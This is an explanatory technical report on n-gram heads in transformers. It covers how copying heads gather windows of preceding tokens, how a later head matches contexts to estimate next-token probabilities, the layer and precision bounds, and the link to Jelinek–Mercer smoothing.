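# N-gram heads: how transformers combine several preceding tokens to compute in-context statistics

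## Background: attention heads, induction heads and n-gram counts

An n-gram head is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. At each point in a text, the head finds earlier places where the last few words or symbols appeared, and raises the probability of whatever followed them there. Suppose a document has mentioned "the Vellmar Ostrin protocol" once, and a new sentence has just reached "Vellmar Ostrin". The head raises the probability of "protocol", even if the phrase never appeared in the training text. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the name in *In-Context Language Learning* for heads they found in transformers trained on artificial languages. The mechanism combines the n-gram model, an old statistical tool, with the induction head, a circuit that researchers at Anthropic described in 2021.

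### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a transformer, each position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer in turn adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

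A typical layer holds several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query at position i meets the key at each position j up to and including i:

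score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j)

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, j′)) over all j′ ≤ i

output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) × value(j) over all j ≤ i

The head passes this output through one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are separable. The softmax in the second line matters for counting because its exponential gives nearly all the weight to positions whose scores exceed all the others by a wide margin, and positions with equal scores get equal weight. If four positions match equally well and score far above the rest, the head therefore outputs approximately the average of their four values.

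Transformers also need information about position. One common method adds to each attention score a term that depends only on the distance i − j. Such a term lets a head attend to the token one step back, whatever that token is. A head that does this is called a previous-token head.

### The ordinary induction head

Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights what the heads did in very small transformers, with one or two layers and no feed-forward networks. In the two-layer models they found heads that complete repetitions, which they called induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the input and A appears again, these heads raise the probability that B comes next.

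Suppose the input is C A B D A and the last A is the current token. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so position 3, which holds B, also records that the preceding token was A. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from these copied identities. The query matches the key at position 3, so the head attends there and copies B, and the model predicts B. The match selects the token after the earlier A because each key describes the preceding token. If nothing matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the input and contribute almost nothing.

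A single layer cannot do this well, because it computes each key from one token alone, before any head has added information about the neighbouring token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical paper on the same circuits, cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a one-layer model with one head needs an exponentially larger hidden dimension than a two-layer model to do the task.

To rule out that the heads relied on familiar word pairs, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The ordinary statistics of language don't apply to such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as any head that makes B more likely after A B … A on repeated random sequences. They stress that the rule holds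 whatever A and B are, and that the head does not use a memorised table.

They also claimed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in prediction error as a model receives more of a text. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the top induction heads in 12 language models with the top function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. These results give some reason for the earlier caution about large models, in which matching and copying may be one of several mechanisms.

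There is much less doubt that the circuit itself recurs across designs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked all 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B by a measure that doesn't test for induction, and the top fifteen included four induction heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model that compresses keys and values into one small shared vector. The model had previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, and all five of its detected induction heads were in layer 12.

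The earliest papers hint that some heads match more than one token. Elhage and colleagues note that in some two-layer models a first-layer head attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads "can match back further". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found more definite evidence in a replication printed with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. He replaced the attention scores of trained heads with idealised versions and measured how much of the loss difference from removing the head each replacement recovered. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction heads, adding a longer pattern (A B C … A B, predict C) to the idealised scores recovered a further 10%, so these heads were already sensitive to two tokens of context.

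### N-gram models and the count estimate

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. The simplest way to obtain the probabilities is to count. Let u be a context, meaning a particular run of k tokens, and let m be a possible next token. Write N(u, m) for the number of times m has followed u, and N(u) for the number of times anything has followed u. The count estimate of order k is

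estimated probability of m after u = N(u, m) / N(u)

The current occurrence of u, at the very end of the input, does not enter the counts, since nothing has followed it yet.

Consider the string A B C D B E A B. What should come next?

| Context order k | Context to match | Earlier occurrences | Count estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 tokens in all | B 3/8, A 2/8, C, D and E 1/8 each |
| 1 | B | 2 | C 1/2, E 1/2 |
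| 2 | A B | 1 | C 1 |
| 3 | E A B | 0 | undefined |

At order 1 the input is ambiguous, because B was followed once by C and once by E. An ordinary induction head that attends equally to both places can only split its prediction evenly between C and E. At order 2 the preceding A resolves the ambiguity, because only one of the two earlier Bs followed an A, and the token after that B was C.

The last row shows the drawback of longer contexts, which is that each one occurs less often. With 10 possible tokens, there are 10 contexts of order 1, 100 of order 2 and 1,000 of order 3. If all contexts of a given order were equally common, each would appear in an input of 200 tokens about 20 times, twice and 0.2 times respectively. Longer contexts provide more information about the next token, but the estimates rest on fewer examples, and soon on none. The classical remedy is smoothing, which is any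 rule that moves some probability to continuations that are rare or absent in the counts.

### Names and numbering

Researchers use "n-gram head" loosely. Matching two tokens takes at least two steps. Earlier heads must bring the preceding tokens into each position, and a later head must compare them with the end of the input. Akyürek and colleagues define n-gram heads by the second step, as heads that attend to the tokens after a matching context. But they also show the attention maps of two previous-token heads and one matching head together under the title "N-gram heads in Transformers". Below, "copying heads" means the heads that bring in the preceding tokens, and "n-gram head" means only the matching head. The term "copying heads" comes from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026).

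*What One Cannot, Two Can* formally defines a "k-th order induction head" as a head whose attention score at a position reaches its maximum exactly when the k tokens before that position equal the last k tokens of the input. For k = 1, this is the ordinary induction head. The definition does not specify how much attention goes to positions that match only partly.

Numbering is more confusing, since "2-gram" can mean one matched token or two. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, follow the classical usage and count the predicted token, so their bigram model has one token of context. *What One Cannot, Two Can* counts only the context. Akyürek and colleagues use both conventions. Their 2-gram baseline model conditions on one token, but the "2-gram" that their attention head matches is two tokens long. They also propose fixed n-gram layers,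 abbreviated NGH, with a superscript for the number of matched tokens. From here on, this report uses the context order k, the number of preceding tokens that must match.

| Source | Its term | Context order k |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | bigram, trigram | 1, 2 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | conditional k-gram | k |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 2-gram model, 3-gram model | 1, 2 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | head that matches a 2-gram | 2 |
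| Akyürek and colleagues | NGH with superscript 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

### Counts from the input and knowledge in the weights

A transformer can also predict from n-grams without any matching, because training has stored them in its weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can do is store how often each token followed every other token in the training data. Because "Obama" often follows "Barack" there, the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" in any document. The count estimate of an n-gram head has the same form, but its counts come from the current input.

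The two are easy to confuse because both may begin with heads that collect a window of preceding tokens. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) prove that for any n-gram model, one can build a transformer that reproduces it using n − 1 heads, each attending to a different one of the n − 1 preceding positions. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) gives such a construction, in which head h retrieves the symbol h steps back. These are copying heads in the sense used here. However, the transformer then looks up the window in a fixed table of probabilities, so its prediction doesn't depend on whether the same window occurred earlier in the input.

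Trained models contain heads of this sort too. The post *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* describes three first-layer heads that attend mainly to the previous five tokens and detect known n-grams. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls heads that memorise n-grams "multigram heads", and finds one that is especially relevant to phrases from news articles, such as "Associated Press". These multigram heads are not n-gram heads, despite the similar name.

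### The in-context Markov task

In ordinary text both kinds of knowledge help, and a correct prediction seldom reveals which one produced it. Researchers therefore train small transformers on data where stored n-grams are useless. A Markov chain of order k is a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. In the in-context Markov task, every training sequence comes from a different chain:

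1. For each possible context of k tokens, draw a random probability distribution over the next token.
2. Pick the first k tokens at random, then generate the rest of the sequence from these distributions.
3. Ask the model to predict the next token from the sequence so far, without showing it the distributions.
4. Discard the distributions and draw new ones for the next sequence.

The token 2 may follow the token 1 nine times out of ten in one sequence and hardly ever in the next, so memorising the probabilities from either sequence does not help with a third. Training can instead encode in the weights a procedure for estimating the probabilities from each new sequence.

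Edelman and colleagues mostly use order 1 with two or three different tokens, and draw the distributions uniformly from all possible ones. They draw the first token of each sequence from the chain's long-run distribution rather than uniformly, but the difference becomes negligible as the sequence grows. D'Angelo and colleagues state the task for any order k. They score the model only on the token that follows the sequence, whereas Edelman and colleagues average the error over all positions.

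The task is useful because its best solution is known. If the distributions for different contexts are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, the optimal predictor is the count estimate of order k with a small constant added to each count, a simple form of smoothing. Researchers can measure how far a trained transformer's predictions are from this optimum and from the lower-order estimates. A model that has learned only an ordinary induction head should do well on chains of order 1 but fall short of the optimum on chains of order 2.

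Edelman and colleagues contrast their task with an earlier one by Bietti and colleagues (2023), in which all sequences come from the same Markov chain, except that each sequence has its own fixed continuation after certain trigger tokens. A model of these sequences needs stored bigram statistics to predict most tokens and an induction head to predict the rest. Akyürek and colleagues generate their sequences with random automata instead of Markov chains. An automaton's next symbol depends on a hidden state, which a fixed number of preceding tokens may not be enough to determine.

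## How earlier heads gather a window of preceding tokens

Copying heads must supply an n-gram head with a window of k tokens for its query and for each of its keys. The query's window ends at the current token, but each key's window ends one token before the key's own position. For example, suppose k is 2 and the input is C A B D A B. To predict that D comes next, the head must match the final A B to the earlier A B and copy the token that followed it. The vector at position 6, where the current token is B, must therefore contain "A B", and so must the vector at position 4, which holds D. If the key windows ended at their own positions, the head would match position 3 and copy B instead of D.

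Researchers have found three ways to gather these windows: several heads in the same layer, heads in successive layers, and a single head that combines the whole window into one vector. The designs differ in how many layers and heads they need, how wide the vectors must be and how precisely the network must compute.

### One head for each distance

The most direct design uses k heads in the first layer, each copying the token at a different distance, from one to k steps back. *What One Cannot, Two Can* credits a two-layer construction with k heads to Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), who studied a more general problem in which the relevant tokens need not be the most recent.

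D'Angelo and colleagues write out the weights for such a layer. They set the part of the attention score that depends on token identity to zero. For the head that copies from distance h, they then add a large constant δ to the score at exactly that distance. At position i there are i places to attend to, so the chosen one gets a weight of

exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + i − 1)

With δ = 10, the head at position 200 puts 99.1% of its attention on the intended token. As δ grows, this attention weight approaches 1 and the head's output approaches an exact copy of that token.

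Each head writes its token into a separate slot, a block of coordinates that no other head uses. Afterwards the vector at position i holds the current token and the k before it, in order. This makes the windows easy to align. The n-gram head's query matrix selects the slots for distances 0 to k − 1, its key matrix selects the slots for distances 1 to k, and the score is the number of places where the two windows agree.

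D'Angelo and colleagues use a simplified transformer that concatenates the outputs of its heads instead of adding them. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for a transformer that adds them and has no feed-forward layers. For a vocabulary of S tokens and order k, its vectors need (k + 2)S + k + 1 coordinates, which is 109 when S = 10 and k = 8. The main resource requirement is the number of heads, since each additional token of context requires another one.

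### Heads in successive layers

A model can also use one previous-token head per layer. After the first layer, each position holds its own token and the one before it. The second layer's head also attends one position back, but that position now holds two tokens, so the head can bring in the token from two positions back as well. The window grows by one token with each layer. Akyürek and colleagues found such stacked previous-token heads in a trained model.

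For long windows, Rajaraman and colleagues let the heads look further back in each layer, so that the window doubles:

| Layer | Distance of the copy | Tokens at each position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In each layer, the head divides its attention equally between the current position and the position at the given distance, then writes the sum of their contents into unused slots of the vector. The original contents remain in the vector, so a later matrix can subtract them from the sum to recover the contents of the other position. For example, if token B follows token A, the vector at B's position contains both B and B + A after the first layer, and subtracting B from the sum gives A.

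Gathering k + 1 tokens takes log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, and the n-gram head needs one more. For order 7, this makes three copying layers and one matching layer. Rajaraman and colleagues omit the extra layer from their theorem, but this appears to be a slip. Without it, the theorem gives one layer at order 1, although their own order-1 circuit uses two, and three layers at order 7, which a lower bound in the same paper rules out for a model of this kind. With the extra layer added, the theorem holds, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the context order.

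### One head with unequal weights

An attention head can spread its attention over the last k tokens instead of picking out one. It then outputs their average, which discards their order if the weights are equal. With k = 2, "A B" and "B A" both become half A and half B. These averages have a cosine similarity of 1, so no later head can distinguish the two windows.

Rajaraman and colleagues preserve the order of the tokens by weighting them unequally. Their head gives the token i steps back a weight proportional to 3^i, up to i = k, so the oldest token in the window gets the largest weight. Tokens further back get zero weight. The head can compute these weights from position alone. If the score at distance i includes the term i × log 3, the exponential in the softmax turns that term into a factor of 3^i.

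At order 2 the weights are 1/4 for the nearer token and 3/4 for the older one, so "A B" becomes 3/4 A and 1/4 B, and "B A" becomes 1/4 A and 3/4 B. The cosine similarity of these two blends is 0.6.

Unequal weights alone can give different windows the same blend. Suppose the weights at order 3 were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, with 3 for the oldest token. In both "A B B" and "B A A", the oldest token would get 3 and the other token would get 2 + 1 = 3, so the two blends would be identical. Powers of 3 prevent such ties because each token's share is a sum of different powers of 3, and two different sets of powers never have the same sum. The shares therefore determine which token stood in which place.

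Powers of 2 have the same property, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them in their outline of the proof before switching to powers of 3 in the full version. Powers of 3 give the oldest token about two-thirds of the total weight, however long the window is. Its share falls towards one half with powers of 2 as the window grows, so it barely outweighs the other tokens combined.

### Why the blends need normalising

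Attention compares vectors by their dot product, and a dot product of raw blends can favour the wrong window. Take "A B" as the end of the input and compare it with all four windows that two tokens can form:

| Earlier window | Share of A, share of B | Dot product with "A B" | Cosine similarity with "A B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.625 | 1 |
| A A | 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| B A | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
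| B B | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

"A A" scores higher by dot product than the exact match because a window that repeats one token produces a longer vector. Dividing every blend by its vector length removes this advantage, so the exact match scores highest. The division cannot give different windows the same vector, because the shares in every complete blend add up to 1, and two such blends that point in the same direction must be equal.

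Layer normalisation, which transformers already contain, can do the division. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation. Rajaraman and colleagues append to each blend a copy of itself with the signs reversed, which makes the mean zero and the standard deviation proportional to the blend's length. Layer normalisation then divides the blend by its length, up to a constant factor.

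The first k positions have fewer than k tokens before them, so their blends could produce false matches. The copying head therefore also writes a number that is larger at positions with a complete window, and the n-gram head adds a corresponding bonus to its scores.

### Two windows from one head

Separate slots allow the n-gram head to shift a window by one token simply by reading different slots. A blend does not, because all its tokens occupy the same coordinates. The model must therefore compute two blends at every position. Let e(j) be a vector with a 1 for the token at position j and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and let C = 1 + 3 + … + 3^(k−1). The window that ends at the current token gives

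u(n) = [e(n) + 3 e(n−1) + … + 3^(k−1) e(n−k+1)] / C

and the window that ends one token earlier gives

v(n) = [e(n−1) + 3 e(n−2) + … + 3^(k−1) e(n−k)] / C

The n-gram head uses u at the end of the input as its query and v at each earlier position as its key. If the normalised vectors are equal, the same k tokens preceded that earlier position.

Rajaraman and colleagues compute u in the first layer and v in the second, and match them in the third. Their construction has one head in each layer and works for every context order. The model can compute the two blends one after the other or at the same time, so *What One Cannot, Two Can* moves both copying heads into the first layer. This leaves two layers, with two heads in the first and one in the second.

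The paper's main theorem removes the extra head too. A single copying head computes v, and the feed-forward network that follows it works out u. Multiplying v by 3 gives

3 v(n) = [3 e(n−1) + 9 e(n−2) + … + 3^k e(n−k)] / C

This agrees with u(n) on all the tokens that the two windows share. It lacks the current token and still includes the oldest one, so

u(n) = 3 v(n) + [e(n) − 3^k e(n−k)] / C

The current token is available in the residual stream. The oldest token, at position n − k, is harder to obtain because it exists only in the blend v(n), but its large weight makes it possible to extract. Its share of v(n) is at least 3^(k−1)/C, while any other token's share is at most the sum of the remaining weights, (3^(k−1) − 1)/(2C). The feed-forward network subtracts this upper bound from every coordinate, and its standard activation function, the ReLU, sets negative results to zero. Only the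 oldest token's coordinate stays positive, and layer normalisation scales it to 1.

For example, position 4 of the input C A B D A B holds D. With k = 2 and C = 4, v is 3/4 A and 1/4 B. Subtracting (3 − 1)/8 = 1/4 leaves 1/2 for A and nothing for B, so the oldest token is A. Multiplying v by 3 gives 9/4 A and 3/4 B. Subtracting 9/4 A and adding 1/4 D then gives 3/4 B and 1/4 D, the blend for "B D", the two tokens that end at position 4.

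The "two layers" in this result are attention layers. The construction has three feed-forward steps between them, or two if the model also normalises the queries and keys in the second attention layer. A standard transformer has one feed-forward network after each attention layer, so the construction uses one fewer attention layer partly by adding feed-forward steps. The version with two steps also omits the bonus for complete windows, so early positions can bias the estimate slightly, but their influence fades as the input grows and contains more true matches.

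### Width, parameters and precision

The designs differ most clearly in how their requirements grow with the context order k. In the table, S is the vocabulary size and T is the input length. The layer counts include the matching layer.

| Design | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Coordinates per vector | Bits per number, order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | k, then 1 | (k + 2)S + k + 1 | log T |
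| Successive layers, Rajaraman and colleagues | log₂(k + 1) rounded up, plus 1 | 1 | at most 2k(S + 1) + S | log T |
| Blend, Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
| Blend, *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 2, then 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
| Blend, *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |

Only the blends have a width and number of heads that do not depend on k. This helps only from order 4 onward, because the side-by-side design needs fewer coordinates up to order 3.

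*What One Cannot, Two Can* also compares total parameter counts. The last column gives the values for 10 tokens, an input of length 200 and order 8:

| Construction | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, 2 layers, k heads | (k + (k + 1)²)(S + T)² + T(S + T) | 3,966,900 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, 3 layers, 1 head | 15(6S + 3)² + (S + T)(6S + 3) | 72,765 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, 2 layers, 1 head | 9(6S + 3)² + (S + T)(6S + 3) | 48,951 |

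The smaller of the two blends has fewer parameters because it uses nine square weight matrices instead of fifteen. The first figure is much larger partly because Nichani and colleagues use a different architecture. Their transformer concatenates outputs, so its vectors get longer with every head, and its parameter count grows with the square of the input length. The comparison therefore overstates how many parameters the side-by-side arrangement itself adds.

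The blends save width by packing more information into each number, so they need higher precision. Suppose one window of eight tokens is seven As followed by a B, and another is seven As followed by a C. They differ only in the newest token, which has the smallest weight. With powers of 3, A has 3,279 of the 3,280 units of weight in both blends, and their cosine similarity is only about 9 × 10⁻⁸ below 1. This gap is close to the smallest difference that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish just below 1, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The n-gram head would also have to multiply its scores by tens of millions before the softmax gave nearly all its weight to the true match.

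Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that on the order of log T + k bits per parameter should suffice for an error proportional to 1/T, but they offer this as a remark and do not track rounding errors through the proof. *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses the same estimate. The claim that a fixed number of layers and heads can handle any context order therefore depends on precision increasing with the order. If precision were fixed, keeping the preceding tokens in separate slots would become more reliable than blending them as the order grew.

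### Limits for smaller models

The proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) that a single layer must be exponentially wider than two covers order 1. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a related bound for order 2, which they call a 3-gram. Their one-layer model may include feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. If it has H heads, d coordinates per vector and p bits per number, and it computes the count estimate to within 1/(3T) on every sequence of three possible tokens, then

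2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

The proof uses the transformer as a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to communicate. Each has a list of m bits, and they want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. By a classical theorem, they must exchange at least m bits in the worst case. They combine their lists into one sequence of blocks, each containing the token 2, one of Alice's bits and Bob's corresponding bit, and end the sequence with 2 1. The order-2 estimate of the probability that the next token is 1 then equals the fraction of Alice's 1s that coincide with a 1 of Bob's. This fraction is above zero exactly when they share such a position.

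In a one-layer model, each head's output is a sum over positions. Alice and Bob can each add up the terms for their own tokens, so they only have to exchange totals, which takes roughly 2pH + dp bits. If the model were too small, they would find the answer with fewer bits than the theorem allows.

This bound rules out a compact one-layer model that is exact on every long input. It permits one-layer models that are large relative to the input. For example, it rules out an exact layer with 12 heads, 768 coordinates and 16-bit numbers only for inputs longer than about 38,000 tokens. The bound also permits a one-layer model that predicts well on typical sequences but fails on specially constructed ones. Neither one-layer proof limits models with two layers.

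Rajaraman and colleagues give a further bound for deeper attention-only models, assuming that the copying heads attend by position alone. The last layer cannot contain an n-gram head of order k if (h₁ + 1)(h₂ + 1)⋯(h_{L−1} + 1) ≤ k − 2, where L is the number of layers and hᵢ is the number of heads in layer i.

Adding a layer therefore raises the product more than adding a head to an existing layer. For order 8, the product must exceed 6. Six heads in one copying layer give 7, whereas three successive layers with one head each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. These are minimums, and the known constructions use slightly more.

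This bound does not apply to the blend because the blend uses normalisation. Even in an attention-only model, one head can combine a whole window in a single weighted sum. But without normalisation, the score does not reach its maximum when two sums agree, as the comparison of "A B" with "A A" showed. The bound also does not settle whether an attention-only model could compute the count estimate without a head that matches the whole context.

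To support the assumption about position, Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on chains of order 1 and averaged its first-layer attention over 100 sequences. At almost every position, the head attended to the previous token, and its attention varied little between sequences. At higher orders, they found that attention depended somewhat on the tokens, so the assumption is less secure where the bound matters most.

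### What training finds

The researchers chose the weights in all these constructions by hand. The constructions prove that a transformer of a given size can gather the window, but training may fail to find such weights or may find a different solution. For example, Edelman and colleagues reported that models with one head per layer did no better than an order-1 estimate on chains of higher order. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained such models for longer, two-layer models came close to the optimal loss on chains up to order 4, and three-layer models did so up to order 8, the highest order they tried. The earlier failures therefore did not show that one head was too few.

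Under the position-only assumption, attention-only models with one head per layer cannot contain an order-4 n-gram head in two layers or an order-6 one in three. The trained models also had feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, which may help to gather or compare the windows. However, low loss does not show which mechanism the models used, and heads that took the tokens into account could also have exceeded the bound.

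*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence from the attention maps of a two-layer model with one head per layer, based on the GPT-2 architecture and trained on chains of order 3 with two possible tokens. In the first layer, the attention weights increased with distance up to three steps back and dropped to zero beyond that. In the second layer, attention concentrated on positions that followed earlier occurrences of the last three tokens.

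A model with one copying head had thus learned to spread its attention over a window of the right length, with the most weight on the oldest token, as in the construction. It may not have learned the exact ratio of 3, since many other sets of increasing weights would also keep the windows distinct. The attention maps don't show whether the feed-forward network recovers the second window by the method used in the proof. The paper's theorem about training covers only order 1, in a simplified model where most of the weights are already in place. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent reliably reaches the two-layer solution for higher orders.

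## How a later head matches contexts and estimates the next token

Once the copying heads have gathered a window of preceding tokens at every position, the n-gram head compares these windows with the end of the input and turns the comparison into next-token probabilities. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out exactly what the head computes when each preceding token has its own slot in the vector. It can do plain counting, but with smaller weights it also uses contexts that match only in part, much as older n-gram models smoothed their counts.

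### The attention score

In a window of k tokens, place 1 holds the newest token and place k the oldest. Let x(i) be the token at position i of an input of length T. The query window holds x(T) at place 1, x(T−1) at place 2 and so on. The key window of an earlier position j holds x(j−1), x(j−2) and so on.

The head compares the windows place by place and multiplies each comparison by a weight βᵣ. Every slot has a 1 for its token and 0 elsewhere, so the dot product of two slots is 1 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise. The score of position j is therefore

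score(j) = sum of βᵣ over all places r where x(T − r + 1) = x(j − r)

The softmax takes the exponential of this score, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Each agreement at place r therefore multiplies the weight of position j by exp(βᵣ). A position with no agreements has a score of 0 and a weight of 1, so it still contributes to the estimate.

The head copies the token at each position j, so its output is a weighted tally of these tokens:

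estimated probability of m = total weight of positions that hold m / total weight of all positions

The main proposition of D'Angelo and colleagues is this formula with the positions grouped by where they agree. Let R be a set of places, let β(R) be the sum of the weights βᵣ in it, and let N(R, m) be the number of positions that hold m and agree with the query at the places in R and nowhere else. Then

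estimated probability of m = sum over R of exp(β(R)) N(R, m) / sum over R of exp(β(R)) N(R)

Here N(R) is the total of N(R, m) over all tokens m. The sums run over all 2ᵏ sets of places, from the empty set to the full window. A positional term removes the first k positions, whose windows are incomplete.

### A worked example

For k = 2 and the input a b c c b a b a c a b, the query window is "a b", with b at place 1 and a at place 2. Nine positions have two tokens before them. Suppose both weights equal ln 3, so each match triples a position's weight.

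| Position | Token there | Two tokens before it | Agreement with "a b" | Weight when counting | Weight with β = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c | a b | both places | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | c | b c | none | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | b | c c | none | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | a | c b | newest token | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | b | b a | none | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | a | a b | both places | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | c | b a | none | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | a | a c | older token | 0 | 3 |
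| 11 | b | c a | none | 0 | 1 |

The count estimate uses only positions 3 and 8, so it gives a and c probability 1/2 each and b probability 0. With the softer weights, a has 15 of the 29 units, c has 11 and b has 3, or about 52%, 38% and 10%. Token a moves ahead because it also followed both partly matching windows. Token b gets its share only from positions that do not match at all.

Which estimate is better depends on how the sequence was generated. If the probabilities after "a b" are unrelated to those after "c b" or "a c", a's lead over c is due to chance. If contexts that end in b tend to have similar continuations, position 6 is evidence for a.

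### When the head becomes a counter

As the weights grow, exact matches outweigh everything else and the head approaches the count estimate. They have to grow quite large, because near misses are much more common than exact matches. Suppose that there are S possible tokens, that all contexts are equally common and that the tokens in a window are independent. With the same weight β at every place, the weight on inexact matches relative to exact ones is then about

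(1 + (S − 1) exp(−β))ᵏ − 1

With a vocabulary of five tokens and order 2, β must reach about 6.7 to push this ratio below 1%. With 50,000 tokens, a typical size for a language model, it must reach about 16. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which applies the same matching idea to grids of cells instead of text, gives explicit bounds for two errors that finite weights introduce. One is this leakage, and the other arises when exact matches do not all get the same score.

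The ratio above does not depend on the length of the input, so a head with fixed weights mixes in the same proportion of partly matching contexts however many exact matches it has. As the input grows, its estimate need not converge to the true probabilities, whereas the count estimate does. To work well on both short and long inputs, a soft head needs larger weights for the long ones.

### Three classical ways to smooth

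Counting fails on short inputs because it assigns zero probability to any continuation that has not yet appeared. Early speech recognisers had the same problem. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, give the example of "burnish the". If the pair never occurs in the training text, a speech recogniser that relies on counts cannot output it, however clear the audio is.

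Add-α smoothing adds a constant α, called a pseudo-count, to every count:

estimated probability of m after u = (N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + αS)

This rule is optimal for the in-context Markov task with unrelated contexts, but it works badly for real language. Add-α smoothing gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither has occurred, although "the" is far more common than "thou". Additive methods did poorly when Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods on news text and other corpora.

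Jelinek–Mercer smoothing takes a weighted average of count estimates of different orders. For order 2, it gives weight λ₂ to the estimate based on the last two tokens, λ₁ to the estimate based on the last token, and λ₀ to the overall token frequencies, with the weights adding up to 1. The estimate for a rare context can then use counts from shorter contexts, which occur more often.

Katz back-off estimates the probability of each continuation seen after the longest context from its count there, reduced by the Good–Turing formula. This formula treats a sequence seen r times as if it had occurred (r + 1) n(r + 1) / n(r) times, where n(r) is the number of different sequences seen exactly r times. The reduction frees some probability, which Katz back-off distributes among the unseen continuations according to the next shorter context.

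### The head as a mixture of orders

The n-gram head has a close relationship with Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which a change of variable brings out. Let all places have the same weight β and write γ = exp(β) − 1. A position that agrees at both places of an order-2 window has the weight

exp(2β) = (1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ²

One can divide this weight among four patterns. The position contributes 1 to the pattern that requires no agreement, γ to each pattern that requires agreement at one particular place, and γ² to the pattern that requires both. A position that agrees at one place has a weight of 1 + γ and contributes to two patterns. The same expansion works at any order. Let K(R, m) be the number of positions that hold m and agree at least at the places in R, and let K(R) be its total over all tokens. The estimate becomes

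estimated probability of m = sum over R of γ^|R| K(R, m) / sum over R of γ^|R| K(R)

where |R| is the number of places in R. In the example, γ is 2:

| Pattern to match | Order | Matching positions | Followed by | Weight per position | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything | 0 | 9 | a 3, b 3, c 3 | 1 | 9 |
| newest token b | 1 | 3 | a 2, c 1 | 2 | 6 |
| older token a | 1 | 3 | a 2, c 1 | 2 | 6 |
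| a b | 2 | 2 | a 1, c 1 | 4 | 8 |

The head's prediction is thus a weighted average of the order-0, order-1 and order-2 estimates, with weights 9/29, 12/29 and 8/29. Order 2 gets only 28% of the weight even though there are two exact matches. D'Angelo and colleagues write that the mixture concentrates on the highest order when exact matches are present, but this is true only if γ is large enough.

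The mixing shares depend on the counts in the current input. If "a b" had never occurred before, K for the full window would be zero and the lower orders would make up the whole prediction. D'Angelo and colleagues contrast this with fixed Jelinek–Mercer shares, but the contrast applies mainly to the simplest version of that method. In the fuller version that Chen and Goodman describe, contexts with similar counts form a group with its own share, so a frequent context can also get more weight than a rare one. Those shares are tuned on held-out text, while the head computes every share from the current counts and a single number γ.

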